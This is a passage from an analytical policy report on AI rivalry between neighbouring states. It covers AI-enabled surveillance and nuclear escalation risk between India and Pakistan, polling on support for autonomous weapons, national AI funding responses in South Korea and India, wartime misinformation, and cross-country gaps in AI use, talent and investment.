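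Khan describes the fourth step as "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure. The third step has already partly happened. In May 2025, India struck air and missile bases that, according to SIPRI's yearbook, probably have nuclear-related roles.

The Nasr shows why the second step is plausible. Its short range would force its crews to operate near the border, where the Indian army's software predicts the positions of guns and missile units. There is no public evidence that India uses the tool to track nuclear launchers, but Pakistani planners would find it hard to ignore the possibility, especially since the Indian army claims 94 per cent accuracy. Crews could hide by keeping their radios silent, but then headquarters would find it harder to stop them from firing.

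Invented numbers can illustrate the pressure on the weaker state. Suppose it has 40 mobile launchers, and its neighbour has a 50 per cent chance of finding each one and destroys 80 per cent of those it finds. On average, 24 launchers survive. If better software raises the chance of finding each launcher to 90 per cent, only about 11 survive. The weaker state would then need about 86 launchers for an average of 24 to survive. It could buy more launchers, or it could threaten nuclear use earlier at almost no cost.

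On the same figures, if each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance of destroying all 40 is only about two in a million, even with the better software. Pakistan would almost certainly keep some weapons, and India would know it, which is a reason for calm. The assumption of independence is optimistic, though, because a software update that reveals how one launcher hides might reveal how all of them do.

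Warning time is short even without AI. India's BrahMos cruise missile flies at nearly three times the speed of sound and covers 300 kilometres in about five minutes. If operators need three minutes to detect and confirm an attack, leaders have two minutes to respond. India and Pakistan traditionally kept warheads and missiles apart in peacetime, which made a hasty launch harder. National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) reports that India now seems to keep a few warheads on missiles. The change may have more to do with China, but Pakistan still has to plan for it.

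Indian and Pakistani officials have drawn opposite conclusions from 2025. In India, many see the operation as proof that Pakistan's nuclear threats are a bluff and that India can strike conventional targets without crossing a nuclear threshold. Pakistanis tend to argue that their air force stopped India by conventional means, so Pakistan never needed to issue a serious nuclear threat. Each side therefore has a reason to be confident in the next crisis. If India strikes harder because it expects restraint, and Pakistan retaliates harder because it thinks retaliation worked before, both could reach the nuclear threshold sooner than they expect.

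The outcome in 2025 was more reassuring than either account. SIPRI, quoted in The Tribune's *India, Pakistan developing new nuclear weapon delivery systems* (2026), found that both sides took "deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level", but it still warned of a risk of rapid and unexpected escalation. Khan also notes that neither government supports letting machines decide on nuclear use. This rules out one danger but not the sequence described above, in which people make every decision while short of time and afraid for their forces.

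### Can better surveillance prevent false alarms?

Better sensors and software could also make nuclear war less likely. A commander with clearer information is less likely to mistake an exercise for an attack, or a flock of birds for a drone swarm. Khan accepts that automation can reduce some human errors. If software also cut detection and confirmation from three minutes to one, leaders in the BrahMos example would have four minutes to decide instead of two.

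An accident in March 2022 gives this argument some support. India mistakenly fired an unarmed missile, apparently a BrahMos, into Pakistan. Pakistan did not retaliate, and said its air defence operators had tracked the missile from the start. But this was a single missile in peacetime, and the same radar track would have looked much more like an attack during the fighting of May 2025.

Using several sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a radar and a satellite each give a false alarm on one crisis night in 100. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong on one night in 10,000. If both feed the same software and the software causes the error, that rises to one night in 100, and the officers on duty may feel surer because two sensors agree. Khan calls the tendency to trust a machine's output *automation bias* and warns that deception and electronic warfare make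 it especially dangerous in a crisis. An enemy that learns how the software classifies tracks could also feed it false ones. Khan suggests a second check before automated defences widen their range of targets.

The effect of better surveillance depends on what each state watches. When Pakistan monitors its own airspace, it can rule out false alarms, which also benefits India. When India tracks Pakistani launchers, it may see that they haven't moved and avoid a mistaken strike, but Pakistan will worry more about losing them to an attack. Better surveillance is therefore most likely to prevent a nuclear crisis if the weaker side also has good early warning. India is currently investing far more in satellites than Pakistan, which relies heavily on China's.

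China has offered Pakistan the KJ-500, a radar aircraft that could give Pakistani officers earlier warning of an Indian attack and more time to check whether the warning is correct. India has good reason to object, because the KJ-500 could also guide Pakistani fighters towards Indian aircraft, as Pakistan's Swedish-made radar planes reportedly did in May 2025.

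## Public perceptions and pressure on governments

An air force can give a military reason for wanting a radar aircraft such as the KJ-500, but governments also spend money on weapons and AI because of what people at home believe about a rival. Those beliefs may be wrong. Belief in a gap can lead to spending in three ways. Voters may fear that their country is falling behind. Leaders may want the prestige of an advanced technology, even if no neighbour threatens them. Officials or companies that already wanted money may cite a rival's progress to get it.

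Ministers usually defend a new programme in the same words in all three cases, so their speeches are poor evidence. When the plan began, what the state bought and who received the money are more useful evidence.

| Source of pressure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' fear | Polls shift before the decision, and spending rises most near elections | The government decided before the public had heard of the rival's advance |
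| Leaders' prestige | The state buys things it can display, and copies friendly countries as well as rivals | The state keeps the programme secret, or spends on training and spare parts |
| Officials and firms seeking funds | The proposal is older than the rival's advance, and its sponsors get the money | The plan is new and its main backers gain little from it |

Public opinion often combines with other motives. In a doctoral thesis on technology and national security, Singer (2024) credits public opinion with shaping the American effort to land on the Moon, which was also a bid for prestige and brought aerospace companies a great deal of business.

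### Support for AI weapons when a rival has them

In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Michael Horowitz (2016) describes a survey experiment with a convenience sample of American adults. He randomly varied the information respondents received. Some got no context, while others read, for example, that autonomous weapons would protect US troops or that other countries were already developing them. With no context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

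The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose own survey had found most Americans opposed to the weapons, objected on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz's experiment gave people reasons to support them but no reasons to oppose them, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. Horowitz replied that the public already leaned against the weapons, so the useful test was whether favourable arguments could change people's minds. Carpenter is probably right if the aim is to find out what people believe unprompted. But Horowitz's design is closer to how arms competition works, since a defence minister seeking a bigger budget will mention the rival without mentioning the risk of malfunctions.

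In polls, more Americans support military AI when asked to suppose that other countries are developing it. In a 2018 survey cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30 per cent supported developing AI for warfare, rising to 45 per cent if adversaries were doing so. In a 2025 Gallup poll, reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 per cent wanted the United States to develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent did not. If other nations developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. Strong support also rose, by 13 points to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

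The two polls were seven years apart, but support rose by almost the same amount in each, 15 points and 14. Horowitz once told students that when adversaries have the technology, moral qualms "go away" (The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*). That overstates the shift, because about a third of Gallup's respondents still objected. Gallup also seems to have asked the same people both questions, so they could easily guess what was supposed to change their minds.

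DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, avoided that problem by randomising what their 2,500 American respondents learned. Respondents were more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when told that rivals were already developing them, but also when told that allies were, which is harder to explain by fear. They may have taken the allies' example as a sign that the weapons were acceptable, or disliked the thought of being less advanced than their friends. Information about other countries' programmes had no effect on support for global limits on such weapons, so people can evidently want to match a rival and also want a treaty that restrains both sides.

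People can support developing a weapon without supporting its use. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 per cent favoured deployment (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

If Gallup's figures applied to two neighbouring democracies, opponents of developing the weapons would outnumber supporters in both by 48% to 39% as long as neither state was developing them. Once voters in one country believed that the other had started, supporters there would lead by 53% to 32%. Governments that followed public opinion could therefore stay out of the competition indefinitely, but a false report that a neighbour had started could also lead them to enter it.

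### Evidence from Asia and Europe

The most relevant experiment would be to tell Greeks about a new Turkish AI system, or Indians about a Pakistani one, and measure how their opinions change, but researchers do not seem to have run it. The closest cross-national experiment, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. It varied the risk that a weapon would hit the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The risk changed people's answers in a similar way in all four countries, while the enemy's identity made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The experiment did not vary the enemy's weapons, so it does not show how a rival's AI would affect public opinion.

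A larger survey suggests that public support for military AI is linked to perceived threats, but only weakly. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. In Finland, each point of distrust was associated with 0.05 points more support, so the most and least trusting Finns would differ by about 0.3 points, other things being equal. Across all nine countries, each point of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, a difference of 2.7 points between the ends of the scale.

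Taiwan fits the fear explanation less well. Support for military AI was relatively high there, but it had no clear connection with distrust of China. Support was also high in China. The survey measured associations at a single moment and gave respondents no new information about a rival.

People with a hostile neighbour do not reliably favour autonomous weapons either. A 2018 poll asked 18,795 people in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* reports the highest support in India, at 50 per cent, and Israel, at 41 per cent, as one would expect if fear drove it. But support did not exceed 20 per cent in South Korea or Turkey, which were also polled according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which used the poll in its campaign for a ban.

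Attitudes to nuclear weapons in Japan and South Korea offer a comparison from two neighbouring states. Dang's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (The Star, 2026) reports a survey of officials, politicians, academics and executives in which 75 per cent of South Koreans and nearly 80 per cent of Japanese opposed or were unsure about their own country acquiring nuclear weapons. It adds that support in either country could rise rapidly if the other acquired them first. Among the South Korean public, however, over 72 per cent already supported a national arsenal in a 2024 poll. South Korea has not built one, so even a large and lasting public majority does not force a government to act when its experts disagree.

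### South Korea after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in four of five games of the board game Go in Seoul. The match shocked the public, and newspapers worried that South Korea was falling behind in an important industry. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye announced 1 trillion won (about $850 million) in AI funding over five years. She called the country "ironically lucky" to have had the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

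According to Gizmodo Australia, the research centre was already being planned before the match. The Slashdot post *South Korea Commits $863 Million To AI Research After AlphaGo 'Shock'* quotes Nature's report that it was "not immediately clear" whether the money was new or had been allocated earlier. The match may therefore have changed the date and size of the announcement more than the policy.

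The timing fits the voter explanation, since a parliamentary election was less than four weeks away. There is also some evidence that firms were seeking funds. Six companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, planned to put about 3 billion won each into the centre (Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*), a total of about 18 billion won, or less than 2 per cent of what the government promised. The science ministry said it would pay for core research projects once the companies had set up the institute (GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*). Some academics complained that industry was getting the money (Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*). This shows who benefited, but not that the companies had lobbied for the money.

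A foreign company won the match and no neighbour of South Korea gained anything, so the episode is weak evidence about regional rivalry, though it is good evidence that a public defeat can speed up spending. South Korea also did not catch up quickly. Analysts in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* still considered it far behind China and the United States, despite the excitement about AI. The government has since gone much further. According to the OECD, more than 10,000 of the processors in a recent state-funded programme are for government-led projects, including a national foundation model.

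### India after DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek was a more direct test, because China is India's neighbour and military rival. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Ten days later, India's technology ministry called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other software can run on (*India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*). The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised that several would be ready in eight to ten months.

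But in March 2024 the cabinet had already approved the programme that would pay for them, the 10,372-crore-rupee ($1.2 billion) IndiaAI Mission (Aryan, 2025, *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*). The plan included domestic models and at least 10,000 GPUs, the processors used to train them. On 30 January 2025, the government said it had lined up suppliers for 18,693 GPUs (Rediff, *India to Create Own Foundational AI Model*). Ministries do not normally choose suppliers on that scale in ten days, so the purchasing must have begun before R1 came out.

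| | South Korea, 2016 | India, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned before the shock | Research centre; possibly some of the money | The mission, its budget, shared computing and domestic models |
| Announced after it | 1 trillion won; a council on research policy | Call for model proposals; a deadline of eight to ten months |
| Judgement | Faster, and perhaps larger | Faster, with a more ambitious public promise |

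Prestige probably explains part of the promise. Vaishnaw said the Indian model would be "world-class" and able to compete with the best anywhere, according to the Deccan Chronicle. In May, he spoke of keeping India among the top five AI nations and expected the model by the end of 2025 (Storyboard18's *India to produce first indigenous chip, develop foundational AI model by year-end* (2025)). The original promise implied a release by the end of November at the latest, so the deadline had slipped within four months. Computing capacity grew faster than promised, passing 34,000 GPUs by the end of May (Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025)).

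DeepSeek also affected Indian policy for reasons other than fear or prestige. Priyadarshini (2025) reports that Vaishnaw praised the company for showing that a country could develop AI without massive investment. A rival's success can show that a project is cheaper than expected, which makes it more attractive even to a government that feels no threat. India also planned to host DeepSeek's model on its own servers, so that Indians could use it without sending their data to China. That plan makes sense for a government trying to catch up, but would be odd for one that saw the model mainly as a weapon.

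### The information contest of May 2025

During the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan, the public in both countries saw many false reports and misleading videos. On the night of 8–9 May, Indian television channels reported that India's navy had attacked Karachi's port, and some reported that Islamabad had fallen. Several Indian outlets used a fabricated video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit the loss of two fighters. The Pakistani government's X account posted a clip from the video game Arma 3 as real combat footage. When CNN asked Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, for proof that his forces had shot down Indian jets, he cited social media.

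AI was useful for faking a known person's voice, but people could mislead just as well with video game clips or old footage from another war. The channels that repeated the claims may have mattered more than the tools used to make them.

False reports could have made the fighting harder to stop. Viewers who believed that Karachi was burning might have seen a ceasefire as throwing away a victory, and reports of invented atrocities might have led others to demand revenge. The ceasefire did anger some nationalists. After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced it on 10 May, they abused him and his family online so heavily that he locked his account on X.

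However, the abuse came after the decision and did not reverse it. The ceasefire began less than two days after the wildest broadcasts. Exaggeration may even have helped the ceasefire, because each government could tell its public that it had won. Pakistan promoted its army chief to field marshal ten days later. India did not acknowledge losing aircraft until 31 May, when the news could no longer create pressure for more strikes. In 2019, too, each air force claimed to have shot down the other's jets, and Pakistan returned a captured Indian pilot within three days.

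So the false claims probably made it politically harder for the two leaderships to stop in 2025, but not so hard that they kept fighting. Saying more would require records of what the leaderships feared from their own publics, or polls taken during the fighting. The next crisis may be harder to end, because people who believe their side won easily will expect at least as much next time.

Officials can also rely on stories that suit them. On 15 May, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting what turned out to be a fake front page of a British newspaper. A lawmaker who believes such praise has less reason to ask whether an expensive aircraft or data link performed as claimed.

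Arms exporters also have an interest in this contest. French officials alleged in July 2025 that Chinese embassies were using the air battle to discourage buyers of the French Rafale fighter and promote Chinese aircraft. That November, a US congressional commission reported that fake accounts had spread AI-generated pictures of supposed Rafale wreckage. China has denied running such a campaign, and France has a commercial interest in the Rafale's reputation. India did lose aircraft, so the false pictures exaggerated real losses, which makes it harder for buyers to judge the claims.

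### Opposition that slows adoption

Public opinion can also delay military AI. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Its average score in Britain, 3.89, was just below the middle of the scale. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) found that people in France, India, Japan and the United States knew little about weaponised AI but leaned against it and mostly wanted it regulated. The Indian result contrasts with the 50 per cent support in the 2018 poll, which suggests that many people have no settled view and respond to the question's wording.

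Some of this opposition would fade if the technology improved. In the *Algorithmic Aversion?* experiment, 999 Americans read about a UN-approved operation against insurgents and chose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one. They generally preferred the piloted drone, but many switched when told that the autonomous one was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that a commander would be responsible for mistakes had no clear effect. A defence ministry could therefore win support by publishing good test results, even if it exaggerated them.

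*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated. Yet Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worried more about AI, including its effect on jobs, were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may think their own army cannot do without such a dangerous technology. Fear of unemployment therefore seems more likely to slow AI in offices and factories than in the armed forces, though Jungherr and colleagues measured it together with other fears and cannot isolate its effect.

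*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, suggests that people who trust the military may also trust it to manage AI fairly. If so, an army with a history of coups or repression could face more resistance to surveillance software than a neighbour's army with a better reputation. People in Japan are markedly more pessimistic about AI than people in China and, in some respects, South Korea, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI in the nine-country survey, so Japanese governments may have to do more to persuade the public to accept it.

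Public disapproval slows a programme only if someone with power acts on it. Estonian World's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, Estonian-led study shows* points out that civilians have little say in military decisions, even though their taxes usually pay for the equipment. Germany is an exception, because parliament must approve large defence contracts. In December 2020, after years of political argument, the Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, blocked a plan to arm the military's drones and asked for more public debate. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament's committees approved the weapons under a government led by the Social Democrats.

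## Gaps in the economy, public services and research

Civilians decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, though they may have little say over the weapons their army buys. This everyday use differs greatly between some neighbours and is easier to measure than military AI.

### Use of AI in the Gulf, South-East Asia and southern Africa

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot or an image generator, in a given period.

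| | July–December 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Qatar | 38.3% | 41.8% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | 26.2% | – (30th) | – (25th) |
| Oman | 24.2% | – | – |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Thailand | – | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| South Africa | 21.1% | 23.1% | – |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Most of the figures up to March come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The Saudi and Omani figures come from Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption*, and the South African figures come from a report by the news site IT-Online. The figures for the latest quarter come from a newswire story on the Thai site RYT9 (2026).

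The Emirates' lead over Qatar in AI use grew from 25.7 percentage points to 28.3 in the first quarter of 2026. Saudi Arabia climbed five places in the second quarter. Saudi AI use is probably a little above 30 per cent, since the country in 25th place a quarter earlier stood at 30.2 per cent, but that is still less than half the Emirati rate. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, reports that the Emirates' lead over second-placed Singapore has also grown, from about 3 points in late 2025 to 9.

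Singapore's rate is nearly five times Thailand's, and whether Thailand is catching up depends on how its growth is measured. By early 2026 Thailand's rate was 36 per cent higher than in the first half of 2025, the second-fastest growth in the world. But it had started at about 9 per cent, so the gain was only 3.3 percentage points. If Thailand kept adding one point a quarter, as it did in the spring, it would need nearly 13 years to reach Singapore's current level. If it kept growing by 8 per cent a quarter, which is the same spring increase expressed as a percentage, it would need about five years.

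The same ambiguity affects the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South. Microsoft warns that the gap is widening, and it did grow from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026. But the ratio of the two usage rates hardly changed over that period, rising from 1.75 to 1.79.

AI use in South Africa is well above the Global South's average of 15.4 per cent. The UN Development Programme's report on inequality between countries, *The Next Great Divergence*, puts use at close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries. If Mozambique, a low-income country on South Africa's border, is typical of that group, South Africans are between four and five times as likely to use AI as Mozambicans.

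### What the usage figures count

Microsoft estimates AI diffusion from anonymised data on the use of its own products, adjusted for the share of devices that run its systems, internet access and population. The technical paper behind the measure, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers 147 economies and adds a correction for mobile use.

That correction matters most where few people own a computer. Suppose a quarter of a country's adults have a computer, half have only a phone, and 40 per cent of computer owners use AI. The national rate is 20 per cent if phone-only adults use AI at half the rate of computer owners, and 30 per cent if they use it at the same rate. The analysts' assumption about phone use therefore changes the estimate by ten points. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) reports that coverage is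 limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so comparisons between those countries and their neighbours are especially uncertain.

Even the Emirates' figure of 73.3 per cent deserves some caution. It is surprisingly high for a country where nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of whom do building or domestic work.

The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who uses one all day, which could hide the more important gap, in how intensively people use AI. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, whose work UNDP's economists cite, distinguished how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people then use it. They found that new technologies reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, but the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries widened, and incomes diverged. AI reached most countries almost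 at once, so if the same pattern holds, the delay will be a poor guide to who gains.

Much of the gap in AI use comes from an older shortage of digital skills. About 70 per cent of people in the Global North have basic digital skills, compared with 48 per cent in the Global South. AI users equal 39 per cent of people with those skills in the North and 32 per cent in the South, so most of the difference disappears. A lagging state may therefore gain more from teaching people to use computers than from building a national chatbot.

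Individual use of AI also differs from adoption by organisations. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports on Microsoft's annual survey of people who use AI at work. In Singapore, 66 per cent of them said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, against 58 per cent worldwide. But only 24 per cent thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, slightly below the global average of 26. These are workers' own opinions, and Microsoft sells AI tools, but the results suggest that Singapore leads its neighbours by much more in what employees do than in how its firms have reorganised.

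Public services show a similar mismatch. UNDP credits Singapore's Moments of Life service with cutting paperwork for new parents from about 120 minutes to 15. The service dates from 2018, before modern chatbots, and much of the saving comes from joining up forms from different agencies, so it is better evidence of good digital government than of AI. Thailand has few AI users by comparison, yet Bangkok's Traffy Fondue platform has handled nearly 600,000 reports from citizens. (The number of reports does not show how many problems the city fixed.)

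### Computing capacity, workers and investment

A country can lead in AI use while depending on others for nearly all the underlying technology. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, ranked only 21st in use in early 2026. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) has separate indices for the most advanced models, for infrastructure and for use.

Computing capacity is the hardest of these to compare between neighbours, because companies and governments seldom publish how many processors they run. Export licences give a partial view, since licensed processors add no capacity until they are bought, installed and connected to power. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The limit was the same for both, even though the Emirates were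 far ahead of Saudi Arabia in AI use.

The available figures on skilled workers mostly describe basic abilities. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), a presentation of UNDP's findings, reports that only one in four urban residents and fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can use basic spreadsheet functions. These figures give a good indication of how many people could use AI at work, but little indication of how many could build it.

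Investment figures have the opposite weakness, since they track large deals and miss ordinary firms. The French development agency's index instead estimates a country's potential for AI investment from its economy, digital infrastructure and other conditions (AFD, 2026). The world average is 53, which the agency calls intermediate, and scores differ widely between and within regions. A high score means that money could be well spent in a country, but does not guarantee that anyone will invest there.

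The cost of using AI for research may become a larger barrier than the cost of everyday use. A scientist who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $600,000 a year at list prices, many times a scientist's salary in most of the countries discussed here. A university in a lagging state could use cheaper models, but it would get fewer experiments for its money.

### How a lead spreads

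A lead in one part of the economy can spread to others when people and firms move. Bego (2026), of the London think tank Chatham House, explains in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* that companies locate where they can find engineers, engineers go where there are many employers, and both benefit from exchanging ideas. Promising European start-ups have already moved to the United States and the Gulf because they could not raise enough capital at home.

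A small rise in the rate at which specialists leave can greatly shrink a state's AI workforce. Suppose a lagging state trains 600 AI specialists a year and loses 5 per cent of its specialists annually. Its workforce will settle at 12,000, the level at which departures equal new graduates. If a neighbour's higher salaries raise the departure rate to 8 per cent, the workforce will shrink to 7,500. The state could get back to 12,000 by training 960 people a year, but it would be paying to train 360 more people annually just to replace the additional departures.

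These flows can reverse. Bego writes that in 2026, for the first time, more technology workers are leaving the United States for Europe than are moving the other way. The paper appeared in April, so the comparison covers a few months at most. Emigrants also send money home, and some return with skills and contacts.

Revenue and data go to the firms that supply AI, which are often based in neither neighbour. When an office in Doha or Dubai subscribes to an American model, most of the payment goes to the United States. In Europe, three American companies hold about 70 per cent of the cloud market, according to Bego, and their revenue helps to pay for the next generation of services, which makes it harder for European firms to compete. A Gulf state that hosts a data centre still gets construction work, some jobs and perhaps tax revenue, while neighbours that rent computing from there get only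 the service.

Shared suppliers also decide which languages their products handle well. Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in local languages. In South Korea, use of ChatGPT surged after the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. In Japan, the share of people using AI rose by 3.4 percentage points in a single quarter as models improved in Japanese. But the test Microsoft cites for this progress covers only 14 languages, which include the main language of just three of the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest and exclude Thai, Lao, Khmer and Vietnamese. Language improvements therefore probably explain more of the growth in Japan and South Korea than in Thailand or Laos.

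Schellekens distinguishes two ways in which such differences could increase inequality between countries. A *capability gap*, in UNDP's narrower sense, means richer countries gain more from AI because they already have the digital systems and skills. A *vulnerability gap* means poorer countries are also more exposed to its harms. Vietnam and the Philippines, for instance, may lose jobs in vulnerable industries without having the money to retrain people. Countries with poor registries may leave their neediest citizens out of automated welfare, and weak regulators may have to rely on foreign systems they cannot inspect.

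UNDP forecasts that AI, once widely used, could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth, and that the South-East Asian bloc ASEAN could gain nearly $1 trillion over a decade. These figures are consistent only if the $1 trillion is the increase in annual output by the tenth year. ASEAN's economies produce roughly $4 trillion a year, so an extra 2 points of growth would make annual output about $0.9 trillion higher by then, and the gains over all ten years would add up to about $4.7 trillion. If UNDP means $1 trillion in total, it expects far less than 2 points a year for the region. According to Schellekens's own slides, estimates of the productivity gain vary hugely.

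### From the economy back to security

A richer neighbour can afford a larger army. Suppose two states have equal economies and spend the same share of them on defence, and AI helps one to grow by 4 per cent a year while the other grows by 2. After ten years the first state's defence budget will be 21 per cent larger than the other's, and after twenty years 47 per cent larger. But it gains only about 2 per cent a year on the other's budget, which gives the lagging state time to respond. A growing gap in tax revenue is therefore much less likely to prompt a preventive war than a sudden change in military technology.

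Companies whose products have both civilian and military uses are a quicker route. Bego describes how spending in either the civilian or the military sector can help the other. Silicon Valley grew partly on Cold War defence contracts, which produced semiconductors and satellite navigation that later found civilian markets. Today armies mostly want to use technology that commercial firms have already developed. South Korea brought its large corporations and technology firms into arms production because of the threat from North Korea, and it now exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Israel ranks seventh in one index of national AI industries, although it is 29th in the world by economic output and 97th by population. Many of its technology workers learned their skills in the armed forces.

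These examples are all successes, and each country faced a serious enemy for years. Bego acknowledges that the argument is speculative. Military spending could also hurt a small civilian industry by drawing away engineers the industry cannot replace. If a country has 2,000 good AI engineers and its defence firms hire 500 of them, banks and hospitals will have to manage with the rest until universities train more. Venture capital for dual-use AI in the European Union has grown, by some estimates by around 80 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but from a low base.

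A country that leads in civilian AI use does not automatically gain military skill. The Emirates had the highest rate of AI use in the world, but using chatbots for office work does not teach people how to shoot down drones. When Iran attacked with drones in 2026, Gulf Arab states brought in specialists to help defend against them from Ukraine, which had learned to do this in combat.

Cyber defence depends much more directly on the civilian economy. Banks, power companies and telephone networks are targets in a conflict, and mostly private employees protect them. A state with many software engineers can find and repair weaknesses faster. A neighbour's poor defences may still endanger it, because companies on both sides of a border often share suppliers and network connections. An attacker can break into a regional bank, for example, through its least protected branch. The leading state therefore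 has a selfish reason to help a friendly or even mildly hostile neighbour protect its civilian networks.

Police and border agencies can adapt commercial tools for recognising faces, translating documents and spotting unusual travel patterns. A leading state may then find smugglers or foreign agents sooner. It may also collect data on its neighbour's citizens whenever they cross the border, which the neighbour could reasonably see as a threat. A state can also use these tools against its own people. Schellekens warns that technology bought for safety can come to be used for profiling and discourage people from exercising their rights. A lagging state that buys the system abroad may not know who else can read its border records.

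A state that hosts data centres for its region risks having them attacked, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed. A neighbour that rents computing from them avoids the cost of construction but also loses service in an attack.

### Is the competition zero-sum?

A competition is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. Neighbouring states compete for some things that are nearly zero-sum in the short run, and for others that are not zero-sum at all.

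| What the leading state gains | Effect on its neighbour this year | Effect over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Processors in short supply | Loss, if both are waiting for the same chips | Small, as factories expand |
| Specialists from the neighbour | Loss | Smaller loss if some return or work remotely |
| A large new data centre | Lost investment, but nearby computing to rent | Gain if access is reliable |
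| An open-weight model in a shared language | Gain | Gain, for as long as someone maintains it |
| More productive firms | Cheaper imports, but tougher competition | Depends on which industries the neighbour keeps |

The Gulf is an example of the fourth row. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have backed the Arabic-language models Jais, ALLaM and Fanar respectively, and each has released at least one version for free download. A ministry in Oman can now choose between three models that it did not pay to develop, although the duplicated spending looks wasteful and national prestige was probably part of the reason for it.

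When one country limits data centre construction, its neighbour can benefit. Singapore, which is short of land and power, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Malaysia gained investment and Singaporean firms gained computing capacity nearby, but Johor has to supply the electricity and water. The arrangement works only because the two governments trust each other enough to keep the cables between them open.

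Trade that benefits two rival states may still cause trouble if it benefits one of them more. Suppose each state's economy is worth 100, and trade in AI services raises the leading state's to 103 and the lagging state's to 102. The leading state can now afford a defence budget about 1 per cent larger than its neighbour's.

Refusing the trade would improve the lagging state's relative position only if the leading state would lose more from the refusal. If the leading state could sell the same services elsewhere and reach 102.5, refusing would leave the lagging state at 100, poorer in absolute terms and further behind than before. The leading state would rarely lose more when the refusing state is small and the seller is a company with customers all over the world, but it could if the refusing state were a large market such as India.

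Governments sometimes pay more anyway for a domestic or politically reliable product, an extra cost that Bego calls the "sovereignty premium". The European satellite company Eutelsat won customers in 2025 even though Starlink's network was far more mature, partly because governments feared that the United States might pressure them through its technology companies. The fear is understandable, but if every state in a region pays the premium for its own cloud, model and satellite service, they will all have less to spend on using AI, and their systems may be unable to exchange information about a flood or an epidemic.

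### AI readiness and diplomatic influence

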